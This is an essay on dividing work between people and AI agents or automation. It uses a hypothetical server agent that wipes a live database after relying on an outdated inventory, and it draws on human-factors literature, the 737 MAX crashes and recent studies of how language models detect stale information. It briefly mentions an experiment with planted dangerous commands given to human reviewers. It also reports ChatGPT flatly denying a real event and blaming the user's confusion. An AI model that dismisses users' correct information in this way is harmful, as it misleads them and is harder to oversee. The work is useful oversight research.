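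The server company would have found problems with most of these. The engineer's workload was light, but she had no direct view of either database. She had approved dozens of similar requests, which encourages complacency, and she may have forgotten how to free space on a live database. The inventory was unreliable, and a wipe is irreversible. Automating the information less, by showing the engineer the order times as well as the agent's conclusion, would help more in this case than automating the decision less.

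The levels describe a design better than they predict how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what researchers observe there. A company that chooses level 5 from a table still has to watch how engineers use the system.

### A review of 123 sources

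Dickerson and colleagues searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. They cut these to 2,088 by reading titles, to 638 by reading abstracts, and to 164 by a first reading of the full texts. The final set contained 123 sources, including 44 they found in the reference lists of papers they had accepted.

About 39% of the 123 publications used qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work without measuring performance. Another 24% used quantitative methods, which often simulate the work and measure how well people do it, and 27% used mixed methods. The remaining 10% fitted no category. The team found no meaningful relation between method and year of publication.

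The 111 papers that discussed keeping people in the loop overwhelmingly favored levels 5 and 6, and nearly all argued that people should keep authority over decisions. They also favored divisions that shift during operation over fixed ones. Many warned against automating a task just because a machine could do it, since operators may lose their skills and their understanding of what the system is doing.

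The agreement is broad, but the search method may have made it look broader than it is. To keep the work manageable, the team did not screen the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000. It relied on reference lists to find what it had missed, and these tend to lead back to the same tradition. Most of the qualitative frameworks in the set derive from Sheridan and Verplank or from Parasuraman and colleagues. The review also left out research on driving because it judged the tasks too different from controlling a nuclear process.

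The preference for level 6 also needs care because the level's definition varies. In the standard scale, the person can veto an action before the computer starts it. Dickerson and colleagues describe a system that acts, informs the operator and gives her a set time to intervene. The difference may be small for a valve that she can reopen, but a veto that arrives after a disk wipe has started is nearly worthless, so a designer should write down when the veto period begins.

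### A ruptured steam generator tube

The review covers one emergency in detail. In many reactors, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the steam system. Dickerson and colleagues trace who or what performs each function in the response to a rupture.

1. The automatic protection system shuts the reactor down. If it fails, the operator does so, which makes her the backup for a machine.
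2. The operator isolates the damaged steam generator. She stops its main water supply, closes its main steam valve, drains and blowdown valves, and redirects the auxiliary water supply to the other generators.
3. Natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel. Nobody has to control the flow, although the operator or an automated agent can monitor it.

Because written procedures dictate the steps for isolating the generator, a division by stages would let the plant automate them while the operator concentrates on decisions. But the steps will stop the leak only if the operator has identified the right generator. If she isolates a healthy one, the leak will continue even if every valve moves correctly. The server agent made this kind of error, but it relied on a record someone had typed in, whereas a plant has instruments on the equipment itself.

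A designer can sometimes rely on a physical process, such as natural circulation, instead of assigning a function to a person or a computer. Natural circulation works even when someone has a false belief about the plant. Dickerson and colleagues want allocation methods to include such features alongside operators and AI. They caution that people can still defeat the engineered ones, for example by leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance.

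Software can have similar protection. The server company could configure its storage to keep the contents of any wiped disk for 30 days. The orders would then survive even if the agent, the engineer and the inventory were all wrong about db-2. This takes up storage space and somebody has to test that recovery works, but it removes much of the danger that the other functions exist to control.

### From control rooms to AI agents

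Control-room operators and the engineer on call have rather different jobs, so the consensus in the review does not automatically apply to both. Dickerson and colleagues explain that researchers leave decisions to people because present machines cannot adequately develop and exercise judgement and expertise. This argument rests on ability, so it weakens as machines improve. They also say that the advanced automation in their review differs from agentic AI only in lacking authority to make decisions. The literature therefore contains little evidence about how systems with that authority perform. It can support caution about agents, but it cannot establish that a person would decide better than a current agent.

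The number of decisions differs too. An operator dealing with a ruptured tube makes a few important decisions in a situation she has trained for, while a coding agent may ask its user for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. When users accept nearly every prompt, as they did in Anthropic's data, a system designed for level 5 can drift towards level 7, and the person learns what the agent is doing but rarely affects it.

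Most of the literature recommends automating lower-level work, such as perceiving and identifying things, and reserving decisions for people. The most serious problem with this division is that when the system's information is out of date, a person who only makes the decision will base it on that information. The server company divided the work this way, and the engineer's decision depended on the agent's identification of db-2. The person making the decision also needs some source of information that the system did not supply.

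Other recommendations transfer more easily. Dickerson and colleagues report that operators need displays of an automated agent's status and actions, and controls to redirect, correct or disengage it. The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have meaningful, active tasks at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. Neither requirement depends on the machine having poor judgement, so better models do not make them obsolete.

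### A first division for the server agent

Comparing abilities lets the company assign about half of the eleven oversight functions with some confidence. A script should check assumptions before every wipe, because it can compare two order times in a second and does so the same way every night. Automated monitoring should watch individual commands and stop the obviously destructive ones, because a person would be too slow. The engineer who moves a database should supply the new facts, since he has them first. A database engineer should take over after a stop, at least until the company has tested an agent's ability to recover a half-finished rebuild.

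Approval has to wait until the company has changed the request, because neither candidate can handle approval acceptably now. Repairing harm and changing the system each need to be split between people and the agent. An agent may well reconstruct missing orders from payment records faster than a person, and may find other outdated entries in the inventory, but people would still decide what the company owes its customers and which changes to adopt.

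Comparing abilities gives little guidance on who should set the goal, set limits and answer for results. An agent might draft better limits than the manager would, but the manager should still approve them, because he is the one who can answer for the loss if they are wrong.

The company would have to record the conditions under which each score was true. If it later replaced its order system and new orders went into a different table, the script would keep comparing the newest entries in the old table, find the same time on both machines, and allow the wipe.

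## Why a fixed division fails when the situation changes

The script that compares order times was sensible when the company chose it, but a new order system could make it useless even if no one changed the script. Researchers give two separate reasons why fixed divisions fail. The first is that when a machine takes over a task, the remaining work changes, so earlier measurements of people's abilities no longer apply to it. The second is that the world can change while a machine keeps doing what was correct under the old conditions.

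### What disappears when a machine takes over a task

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that comparing abilities cannot improve coordination between people and machines. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like the one Fitts edited.) In their view, designers who ask only who does what assume that automation moves a fixed quantity of work from one side to the other, when it actually changes the nature of the work, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to the new machine. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

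Before the online shop had its agent, the engineer on call rebuilt databases herself. She logged in to the machine first, and if orders had been arriving there every few seconds, she would probably have seen them. She also knew that the inventory was sometimes out of date and used it only as a rough guide. The company then compared her with the agent at rebuilding databases, and the agent won fairly because it was faster and never skipped a step. Nobody compared them at noticing live orders, because that had never been a separate task, just something that happened when an engineer did the job by hand.

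The change also made mistakes in the inventory far more dangerous, even though the engineers who maintained it had the same duties as before. An outdated entry that would once have briefly confused an engineer could now lead an agent to wipe a database. Measuring more precisely who was better at rebuilding would not have revealed this danger.

Human abilities also depend on the job the designer creates. De Winter and Dodou quote Dekker's later version of the argument, which says that relying on a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones. In a recent example, Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A designer therefore can't predict how well people will review commands without knowing how many each person will review.

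*The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the problem to the origins of the field. It says that human engineering compared workers with machines from the start, then used training, design and automation to try to make workers perform as reliably as machines. By that standard, an engineer who looks around db-2 before following the procedure is wasting time, even though doing so on Tuesday night would have saved the orders.

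Strong empirical evidence supports the claim that automation changes the remaining work. The 1951 air traffic report had already warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual flying. Comparing abilities is still useful, though, because designers can sometimes foresee how the work will change. Anyone who had watched the engineer do three rebuilds by hand would have seen her look at the orders. The US nuclear regulator already expects applicants to identify the human work that their automation creates. The argument does show that a designer should compare whole arrangements, preferably after a trial, because a score for one task leaves out whatever else a person was doing while she performed it.

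### Someone still has to decide what to automate

Dekker and Woods proposed that designers ask a different question about humans and machines: "How do we make them get along together?" Engineers found this hard to use. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of cooperation don't tell an engineer what to automate. They add that researchers can hardly test these theories because they cannot compare how well the theories fit the facts. They also cite Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon the question of function allocation, and Sheridan, who wrote in 2004 that researchers had yet to work out what human-machine cooperation means in useful terms.

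These critics are right that the shop can't avoid the decision, since the agent either has credentials to wipe a disk or doesn't. But in none of their three objections do they dispute that automation changes the remaining work. They ask for a method that accounts for that change and still produces a specification.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that automating part of a job creates new dependencies between people and machines, and that designers have to plan the job and these dependencies as a whole. The dependencies include help that a person could give but doesn't have to.

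Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into two properties that people often confuse. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself in a given situation, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than its ability warrants is over-trust, and giving it less is under-reliance. Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers. NASA feared an expensive failure, so a large team of engineers controlled the rovers in detail and left much of the rovers' ability unused.

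A fixed division can fail even when the machine stays the same, because self-sufficiency always depends on the situation. Two weeks before the accident, the server agent's freedom to plan rebuilds suited its ability, because the inventory was correct. After the orders moved, the agent had the same credentials, software and approval rule, but it could no longer manage a rebuild of db-2 by itself. The company had moved into over-trust without anyone deciding to.

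For the same reason, Bradshaw and colleagues reject levels of automation as a basis for design. They cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Department of Defense to stop debating how to define the levels. The task force reasoned that a mission consists of many functions that change and run at the same time, and that each may need its own division between people and computers. Splitting a task into stages, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, partly addresses this criticism, but a designer who has chosen a level for every stage still doesn't know what the engineer and the agent need from each other.

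### An interdependence table

In 2014, Matthew Johnson, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, and other colleagues published a method they had developed called Coactive Design. The designer breaks a job into steps and lists the capacities that each step requires. For each capacity, she rates every possible performer on a four-point scale: can do it alone, can do it but not with full reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. She then rates the others as helpers, whose assistance may be essential, improve reliability, improve efficiency or be impossible. From these ratings she works out what people and machines must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other's work.

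The table below applies a simplified version to the rebuild of db-2, with the agent as performer.

| What the rebuild requires | The agent as performer | People as helpers | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a full disk | Can do it alone | Little to add | A record that people can look up |
| Knowing which machine is live | Needs help, since it reads only the inventory | Essential: the engineer who moved the orders | A quick way for him to correct the inventory, and a list of the jobs that rely on each entry |
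| Choosing the remedy | Can do it, but not with full reliability | The engineer on call can improve reliability | A request that states its premise and evidence, and a way to correct the premise as well as refuse |
| Wiping and copying the disk | Can do it alone | Cannot undo a wipe | A pause before the wipe, with enough notice for someone to use it |

A designer who only compared abilities would probably give the agent every row except the second. Under the table, the agent can still do the whole rebuild, but the company must first build everything in the last column, all of it for people who do none of the rebuilding. This partly meets the demand for explicit answers. A designer can also use the table to rule out arrangements, such as letting the agent identify the live machine from the inventory alone.

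Johnson's team used Coactive Design in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which people operated simulated disaster-response robots. The team finished first among 26 entrants. The win is encouraging, but the method's effect can't be separated from the team's skill, and good robot software may have mattered as much.

Another limit of Coactive Design is that its table can go out of date, as the inventory did, because the designer fills it in from what she knows at the time. If the shop replaced its order system, the second row wouldn't show that the order-time script reads the old system's table. Planning for interdependence addresses the complaint about substitution, but not later changes in the situation.

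### Right actions in the wrong world

Norbert Wiener's best-known illustration of literal-minded machines is about goals. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he used "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. *Joint Cognitive Systems* (Woods and Hollnagel, 2006) applies the idea to mistakes about facts. A machine may have exactly the goal its owners intended, as the server agent did, and still do harm because its model of the world is wrong.

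From this they conclude that people have to notice and repair the context gap. The argument needs five premises:

1. A machine acts on a world model that its designers and operators supplied, or that it builds from the sensors and records they chose.
2. Sooner or later the world will differ from that model in a way that nobody planned for.
3. The machine will not reliably detect the difference itself.
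4. The machine has enough authority to do harm while it acts on the wrong model.
5. People can notice the difference and redirect the machine in time.

The first premise is close to a definition of a machine that acts on information. The other four are empirical, and each holds for some systems but not others.

The more open a system is, the sooner the world will depart from the designers' model of it. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a lift with a car. A lift runs in a shaft that people keep clear and opens its doors only at a fixed number of floors, so designers can describe nearly everything that will happen to it. A car has to deal with whatever appears in the street. The paper also discusses the digital controllers that keep aircraft engines within safe limits of speed and temperature, which are so reliable that pilots could not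 meaningfully improve safety by controlling the engines directly. A fixed division can work for decades in such a system. The shop's servers are an open system, since engineers move databases, replace software and forget to write things down.

The next section covers whether machines can detect their own errors (the third premise). The company partly controls whether the fourth premise holds. If the storage system keeps wiped data for 30 days, the agent can act on a false belief about db-2 and cause only a brief disruption.

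Designers tend to take the fifth premise for granted, although the evidence for it is the most mixed. Van Paassen and colleagues mention phantom braking, in which a partly automated car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Manufacturers assume that the driver will step in when the automation fails, but the driver has no quick way to override the brakes.

Even if all five premises are true, they don't quite prove that a person has to notice the mismatch. A second machine with separate information could do it, as the order-time script does. But the company can write such a script only after somebody has thought of the error it should catch, so the case for people is strongest for mismatches that nobody has anticipated. That case also depends on people having information from outside the machine's model, which the engineer on call did not have.

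### The 737 MAX accidents

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners severely tested these premises. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

Boeing had added MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift because their angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. According to Van Paassen and colleagues, MCAS activated when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

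Dekker and Woods's *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, analyses the crashes as a case of literal-minded automation. They call a machine "strong" if it has a lot of authority and "silent" if it has low observability, and add that such machines are often hard to direct.

MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although sensors on the outside of an aircraft can fail and engineers normally compare several. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether one faulty sensor could make MCAS act wrongly, but the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. Boeing had not included MCAS in the aircraft's safety case, the formal argument that a design is safe, so nobody had to take the usual precautions. On both flights the sensor falsely indicated a dangerously high angle, and MCAS responded as it should have if the reading had been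 correct.

Each MCAS activation lasted 8.5 seconds according to van Paassen and colleagues, or ten according to Dekker and Woods. MCAS could activate again five seconds later and keep doing so for as long as the sensor reported a high angle. It also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could with their electric trim switches. The crew could have corrected a single activation, but repeated activations caused by one false reading left them struggling to control the aircraft.

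Before the first crash, pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left its name out of their manuals and training. Their instruments did not display the angle of attack. An alert was supposed to warn them if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, but the US aviation regulator learned of it only afterwards. The faulty sensor also set off other alarms and caused instrument errors, so the crews were already dealing with several apparent problems when MCAS activated.

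Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person who could watch the sensor signal throughout either flight. She would have seen the signal indicate a stall from the start, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A stalling aircraft doesn't do that, so she would have concluded that the sensor was broken. Comparing the newest orders on two databases relies on the same kind of reasoning. The evidence of the context gap was available on board, but the pilots had no display of the faulty reading, and the designers had not programmed MCAS to compare it with the aircraft's motion.

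Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist for it, which was to switch off the electric trim and turn a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew had received instructions about this after the first crash. They switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. Their only other way to raise the nose was to turn the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS.

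The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations holds in *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy* that pilots must be able to override or disengage such systems instantly and keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew could disengage MCAS within seconds, but they still lacked practical authority because they could not make the aircraft climb. The switch that disabled MCAS also disabled their own most effective means of control.

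Dekker and Woods report that the engineers counted only the control software as MCAS and left out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots. Many people could therefore say that the automation had not failed, because the software had followed its instructions. The shop could say the same about its agent.

*Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (2023) attributes the crashes to a fixed assignment of control authority, which gave MCAS priority in every situation. Its simulations also showed that the original MCAS could fail in several ways that played no part in either crash. Giving pilots permanent priority would also be a fixed division. The paper points out that human operators can give dangerous commands too, so a rule that always favours the person will fail in a different set of situations.

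The accidents strongly support the context-gap argument's claims about machines, but they count against applying its claim about people carelessly. Boeing did retain a human function, since it expected pilots to notice and stop a malfunction, but it withheld most of what they needed to do so. The company that runs the server agent made a smaller version of this mistake when it gave the on-call engineer a veto but no way to see the orders.

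### Eighteen incidents and accidents

Two crashes of the same aircraft, with the same faulty design, can't show how common the pattern is. In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Woods (2025) summarises their study in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. They used automation-centred process tracing, which reconstructs an event step by step by following the automated systems. They asked how each system's behaviour contributed to the trouble, got in the way or helped. They also traced how mismatches arose between the people, the machines and the situation, and how these were resolved.

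Several of the findings resemble what happened on the MAX. Automated systems counteracted or overruled crews who were trying to recover. Cues were sometimes too ambiguous or unreliable for crews to diagnose the problem, and floods of alerts could hide the important ones. Crews could also be unsure which person or system had authority over which function at a given moment, because the automation could change its own configuration without clearly indicating the change.

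Rayo and colleagues also found that one automated system could hide another's errors, or compensate for them until the aircraft was in a state from which the crew found it even harder to recover. A comparison of one person with one machine would miss this problem. The 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam, which killed nine people, illustrates the danger, though it may not have been among the 18 cases. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut power for landing. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path, which concealed the loss of speed until the aircraft was close to a stall.

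Protective systems could delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis when they missed a failure, and could prompt the wrong response when they raised a false alarm. Connections between systems could also turn backups intended to be independent into a single point of failure. At the shop, an automated check that reads the inventory is not an independent backup, because it shares the agent's source of error.

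Time pressure made these problems worse. Malfunctions could speed up events and leave crews less time than they expected to diagnose the fault, especially in the busiest phases of a flight. When crews struggled to reconfigure the automation, control passed back to them late and abruptly.

According to the study, crews played a central part in resolving these malfunctions, mainly by changing which automated systems were on and what each one controlled, rather than by simply taking over by hand. This supports the premise that people can repair a context gap.

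Woods lists what happened in the cases without saying how often, and a sample of incidents and accidents cannot show how often automation works without trouble or rescues a crew unnoticed. In a 2023 report for the FAA, researchers at the University of Michigan studied accidents that could have ended worse if the crew had not intervened. They identified unusual situations that will probably require human pilots for the foreseeable future. Their sample has the opposite bias because it selects for cases in which human intervention succeeded.

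*Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago and Hansman, 2026) covers airliners from 2000 to 2024. Pilots' responses to failures improved in relatively simple systems, but gaps in their responses appeared in systems with many interacting functions. If that holds elsewhere, people are becoming less able to repair context gaps in the systems where unexpected context gaps are most likely.

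The findings about connected systems plausibly apply to software as well as cockpits, although pilots train for emergencies and sit in front of their instruments, while the engineer on call may be asleep. Woods's main example of a modern failure is the Amazon Web Services outage on 20 October 2025, in which a breakdown in one part of one layer disabled many seemingly unrelated services.

### Are these just ordinary design faults?

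A sceptical engineer could accept the facts about the MAX and still reject the general lesson. Boeing relied on one sensor where standard practice called for at least two, and it let MCAS repeat its action without limit. Both faults have known remedies, which Boeing has applied. The revised MCAS does nothing if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and it acts only once for each episode of high angle of attack. These changes would very probably have prevented both crashes. On this view, the shop also needs better engineering, such as an inventory that updates itself, rather than a theory about people and context.

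The objection is right about faults that engineers already know. No company should assign a person to watch for an error that a simple automatic comparison would catch every time. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) points to a different fix, improving how the controls and displays show what the automation is doing. It notes that automation can perform exactly as designed and still be involved in an unsafe event. A display of the angle of attack and a light marked "MCAS active" would have given the MAX crews a much better chance.

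Adding conditions is less convincing as a general answer, because each new condition describes a situation that someone has already imagined. It also makes the system's behaviour harder for a pilot to predict. The revised MCAS needs five conditions to activate, while the original needed three. When the sensors disagree, the aircraft loses the protection MCAS was meant to provide, and the crew have to know that.

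Comparing sensors can also fail to catch bad data. In 2008 an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched down, injuring more than 100 people, although it had three angle-of-attack sensors and software to reject bad data. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that mislabeled data produced errors too brief for the validation to catch. The crew regained control and landed. Engineers could fix this fault too, but only after it had happened.

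Dekker and Woods dispute the view, which they attribute to Boeing, that pilots could have saved both MAX flights and so nothing about the wider system needs to change. They argue that analysts who find an escape route afterwards have knowledge, time and resources that the crews lacked. The Ethiopian case is especially awkward for Boeing's position because the crew knew about MCAS and used the recommended switches.

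Both camps want engineering changes, but they disagree about what engineers should count as the system. MCAS needed a second sensor even if the system is only the software, but if the system includes the crew, MCAS also needed a display, training and a way to stop it that left the pilots in control. Dekker and Woods accept that technical means exist to make powerful automation safer. They ask companies to treat automation that is wrong, strong, silent and hard to direct as a top-level failure in risk analysis, testing and certification, instead of repairing each case as it appears. They also say research has demonstrated hard limits on how robust highly autonomous systems can be. The accidents are consistent with this claim but cannot prove it.

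Some designers would let the division of work change during operation, which is called dynamic allocation. The shop could tell its agent to hand over to an engineer whenever a rebuild involves a live database. That rule would not have triggered a handover on Tuesday night, because the agent believed db-2 was a standby. A trigger for shifting control has to rely on something other than the agent's belief that may be wrong, such as the order times or a person who knows about the move.

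The order-time script is such a trigger, and it is a good engineering fix. The engineer who replaces the order system is most likely to know that the script will stop working, but only if he knows that it exists and which table it reads. The company can arrange this with little effort by keeping a list of the data each automatic check relies on and requiring anyone who changes that data to retest the check before closing the job.

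## Whether a system can recognise that its information is out of date

The case for relying on people to find context gaps assumes that machines cannot reliably find them. If the server agent could have noticed that its inventory was wrong, the company could have delegated that check along with the rebuild. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* argues that neural networks cannot detect that someone is using them in the wrong context, and so cannot warn anyone. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, however, show that current systems often find a change when they look at a fresh source, but are much worse at recognising when they need to look.

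### Facts, relations and rules

Sometimes a system's information goes out of date because a single fact changes, as when the engineer moved the live orders to db-2. A language model's information is already out of date on the day of its release, because its training data ends months earlier.

The way two facts are related can also change. If the shop replaces its order system, the newest entry in the table that the order-time script reads will no longer show which machine is live.

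Goals and rules change too. Suppose the shop's lawyers tell staff to preserve every copy of the order data for a court case. Rebuilding a genuine standby would then break that rule, even though every inventory entry is correct.

These changes can be detected in different ways. Any program that queries db-2 can detect orders arriving there. A broken relation shows up only if someone tests the conclusion against another source. The lawyers' instruction may exist only in an email, so an agent could monitor every server and never learn of it. Somebody has to tell the agent about a new rule or give it access to wherever rules are recorded.

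### Four checks and what they miss

Designers can choose from several kinds of check for outdated information.

| Check | How it works | In the server case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live search or lookup | The system queries a current source, such as the web or a database | It would have found new orders on db-2 if the agent had queried both machines | Anything the system does not look up, and errors in the source |
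| Change detector | A program compares recent data with a baseline and raises an alarm if they differ too much | It would have shown that orders had stopped reaching db-1 | Changes that do not affect the data it watches |
| Stated confidence | The system reports how sure it is, and asks a person if the figure is low | It would have done nothing, because the inventory expressed no doubt | Errors that the system is sure about |
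| Expiry date | An assumption lapses after a set time unless someone confirms it again | A seven-day limit would have blocked the wipe, because the last confirmation was nine days old | Changes soon after a confirmation |

A common change detector is the cumulative sum. To detect a fall in orders on db-1, it updates a running total every hour:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + expected orders − actual orders − allowance)

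The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. Suppose db-1 normally receives 100 orders an hour, the allowance is 20 and the alarm sounds when S passes 200. After the move, S rises by 80 an hour and the alarm sounds in the third hour. But the engineer who moved the orders would have expected the drop, and could have dismissed the alarm without thinking of the inventory. The detector shows that something has changed, but not which assumptions depended on what changed.

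An expiry date works without detecting any change, so it is useful for rules and other information that no sensor measures. But people can renew entries without checking them, especially if dozens expire on the same day.

### Does confidence fall when facts go stale?

A model's stated confidence would be a good check for outdated information if models became less sure of facts that had changed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Forgetting* on six small open models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something. They separated outdated answers, which named a past holder of the position, from invented ones, which named somebody who had never held it.

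The average entropy of the model's word choices, used as a measure of uncertainty, was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. The model was therefore less confident on average in outdated answers than in correct ones, but the difference was too small to flag outdated answers reliably. A threshold set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of outdated answers, and about 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

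Elbadry and colleagues had more success with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Given one fact that had changed and one that hadn't, the probe ranked them correctly 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged between 49% and 57%, close to chance.

A model cannot contain information about events after its training, so the probe must rely on indirect signs. The researchers' tests suggest that it detects competition between several possible holders of a position. To train such a probe, a company needs access to the model's activations and a set of facts that it already knows have changed. It is not clear that the probe would have helped the server agent, since the outdated fact was in a file and not in the model.

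Asking a model what it knows is also unreliable. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated facts, such as US inflation in a given month, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version, each answer appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission that it was a guess. The researchers counted questions about prices and economic figures only when repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. For interest-rate decisions, they averaged accuracy across rises, cuts and unchanged rates, so always answering "unchanged" would score only a third.

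GPT-5 scored 76% on this measure but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Understating knowledge in this way is fairly harmless for oversight, because it leads to unnecessary checks. More dangerously, Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know facts up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021. The developer's stated cutoff was December 2023, so a company that relied on it would have trusted the model on more than two years of facts for which its accuracy was no better than chance.

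Instructions can also change how often a model claims to know something without making its answers more or less accurate. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that state an overly cautious cutoff date yet invent details about events long after their training ended.

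### Does the system look things up?

A system can replace an outdated fact by searching, but something has to trigger the search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes an instruction, extracted from GPT-4.1-mini, to search whenever the model would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. This works only if the model already recognises that its knowledge might be out of date.

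Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, compared 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 with 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Many of the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". The two models searched on 98% to 99% of these, but on 82% and 77% of the rest. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It often chose "not enough information" instead, even though it had a search tool that could have supplied the answer.

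Each question ran only once per model, and the models did not all receive the same instructions, so small differences between their results mean little. The effect of time hints is more worrying for agents, because instructions at work rarely contain such hints. For example, the instruction "rebuild standby db-2" does not indicate that the machine's role may have changed recently.

Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, now including tests from August 2026) tested four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models were trained. The models could search up to twice per question. They searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, but gave the right answer to only 61% to 71%. When they answered without searching, they were always wrong.

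In a sample of the failures that Kale examined, most came from badly worded searches or from poor and outdated sources, and relatively few from misreading a good source. A simple program that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results raised accuracy to between 85% and 91%. The models in this test, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the best available, so the exact rates are probably out of date. A fixed lookup is more likely to keep its advantage over one that the model chooses, because it removes a decision that the model can get wrong.

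Access to search also made models' stated confidence less useful. On a separate set of 783 questions about older facts, search improved accuracy, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew for all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. A company that asks for human help only when the model's confidence is low would therefore have to choose a new threshold after adding search. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes another problem, in which an outdated document leads a model to answer a question wrongly when it would have got it right without the document.

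### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked several chatbots about the raid a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time on the day it happened. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers.

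Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got the story wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. ChatGPT also offered reasons for the user's supposed confusion, including sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

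Wired called such answers expected behaviour for products limited by a training cutoff. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's stored knowledge was out of date, but not why it answered so confidently about an event it could have looked up. The user's question contained the new information, and ChatGPT treated it as a mistake. An agent that treats corrections as mistakes is harder to supervise than one that is merely out of date.

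### Evidence that the system has already seen

An agent may receive evidence of a change and still act on the old information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 invented conversation histories. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. An assistant planning his commute should infer that he has stopped cycling, even though he never says so.

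The researchers distinguished new information about the same fact, such as signing a lease in another city, from information that affects an old belief indirectly, such as the broken leg. They tested each kind in three ways: asking directly whether the old belief still held, asking for help in a way that assumed it did, and giving the model a task that depended on the current situation. The table shows the share of correct responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the standard models.

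| Type of question | Same fact changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old belief holds | 30% | 14% |
| Gives a task that depends on the current situation | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Indirect changes were harder, but the wording of the request had a larger effect. A model that could identify an outdated belief when asked about it would usually go along with a request that took the belief for granted. The server company's procedure contained this kind of request. It called db-2 a standby and requested a rebuild, rather than a check on whether db-2 was still a standby.

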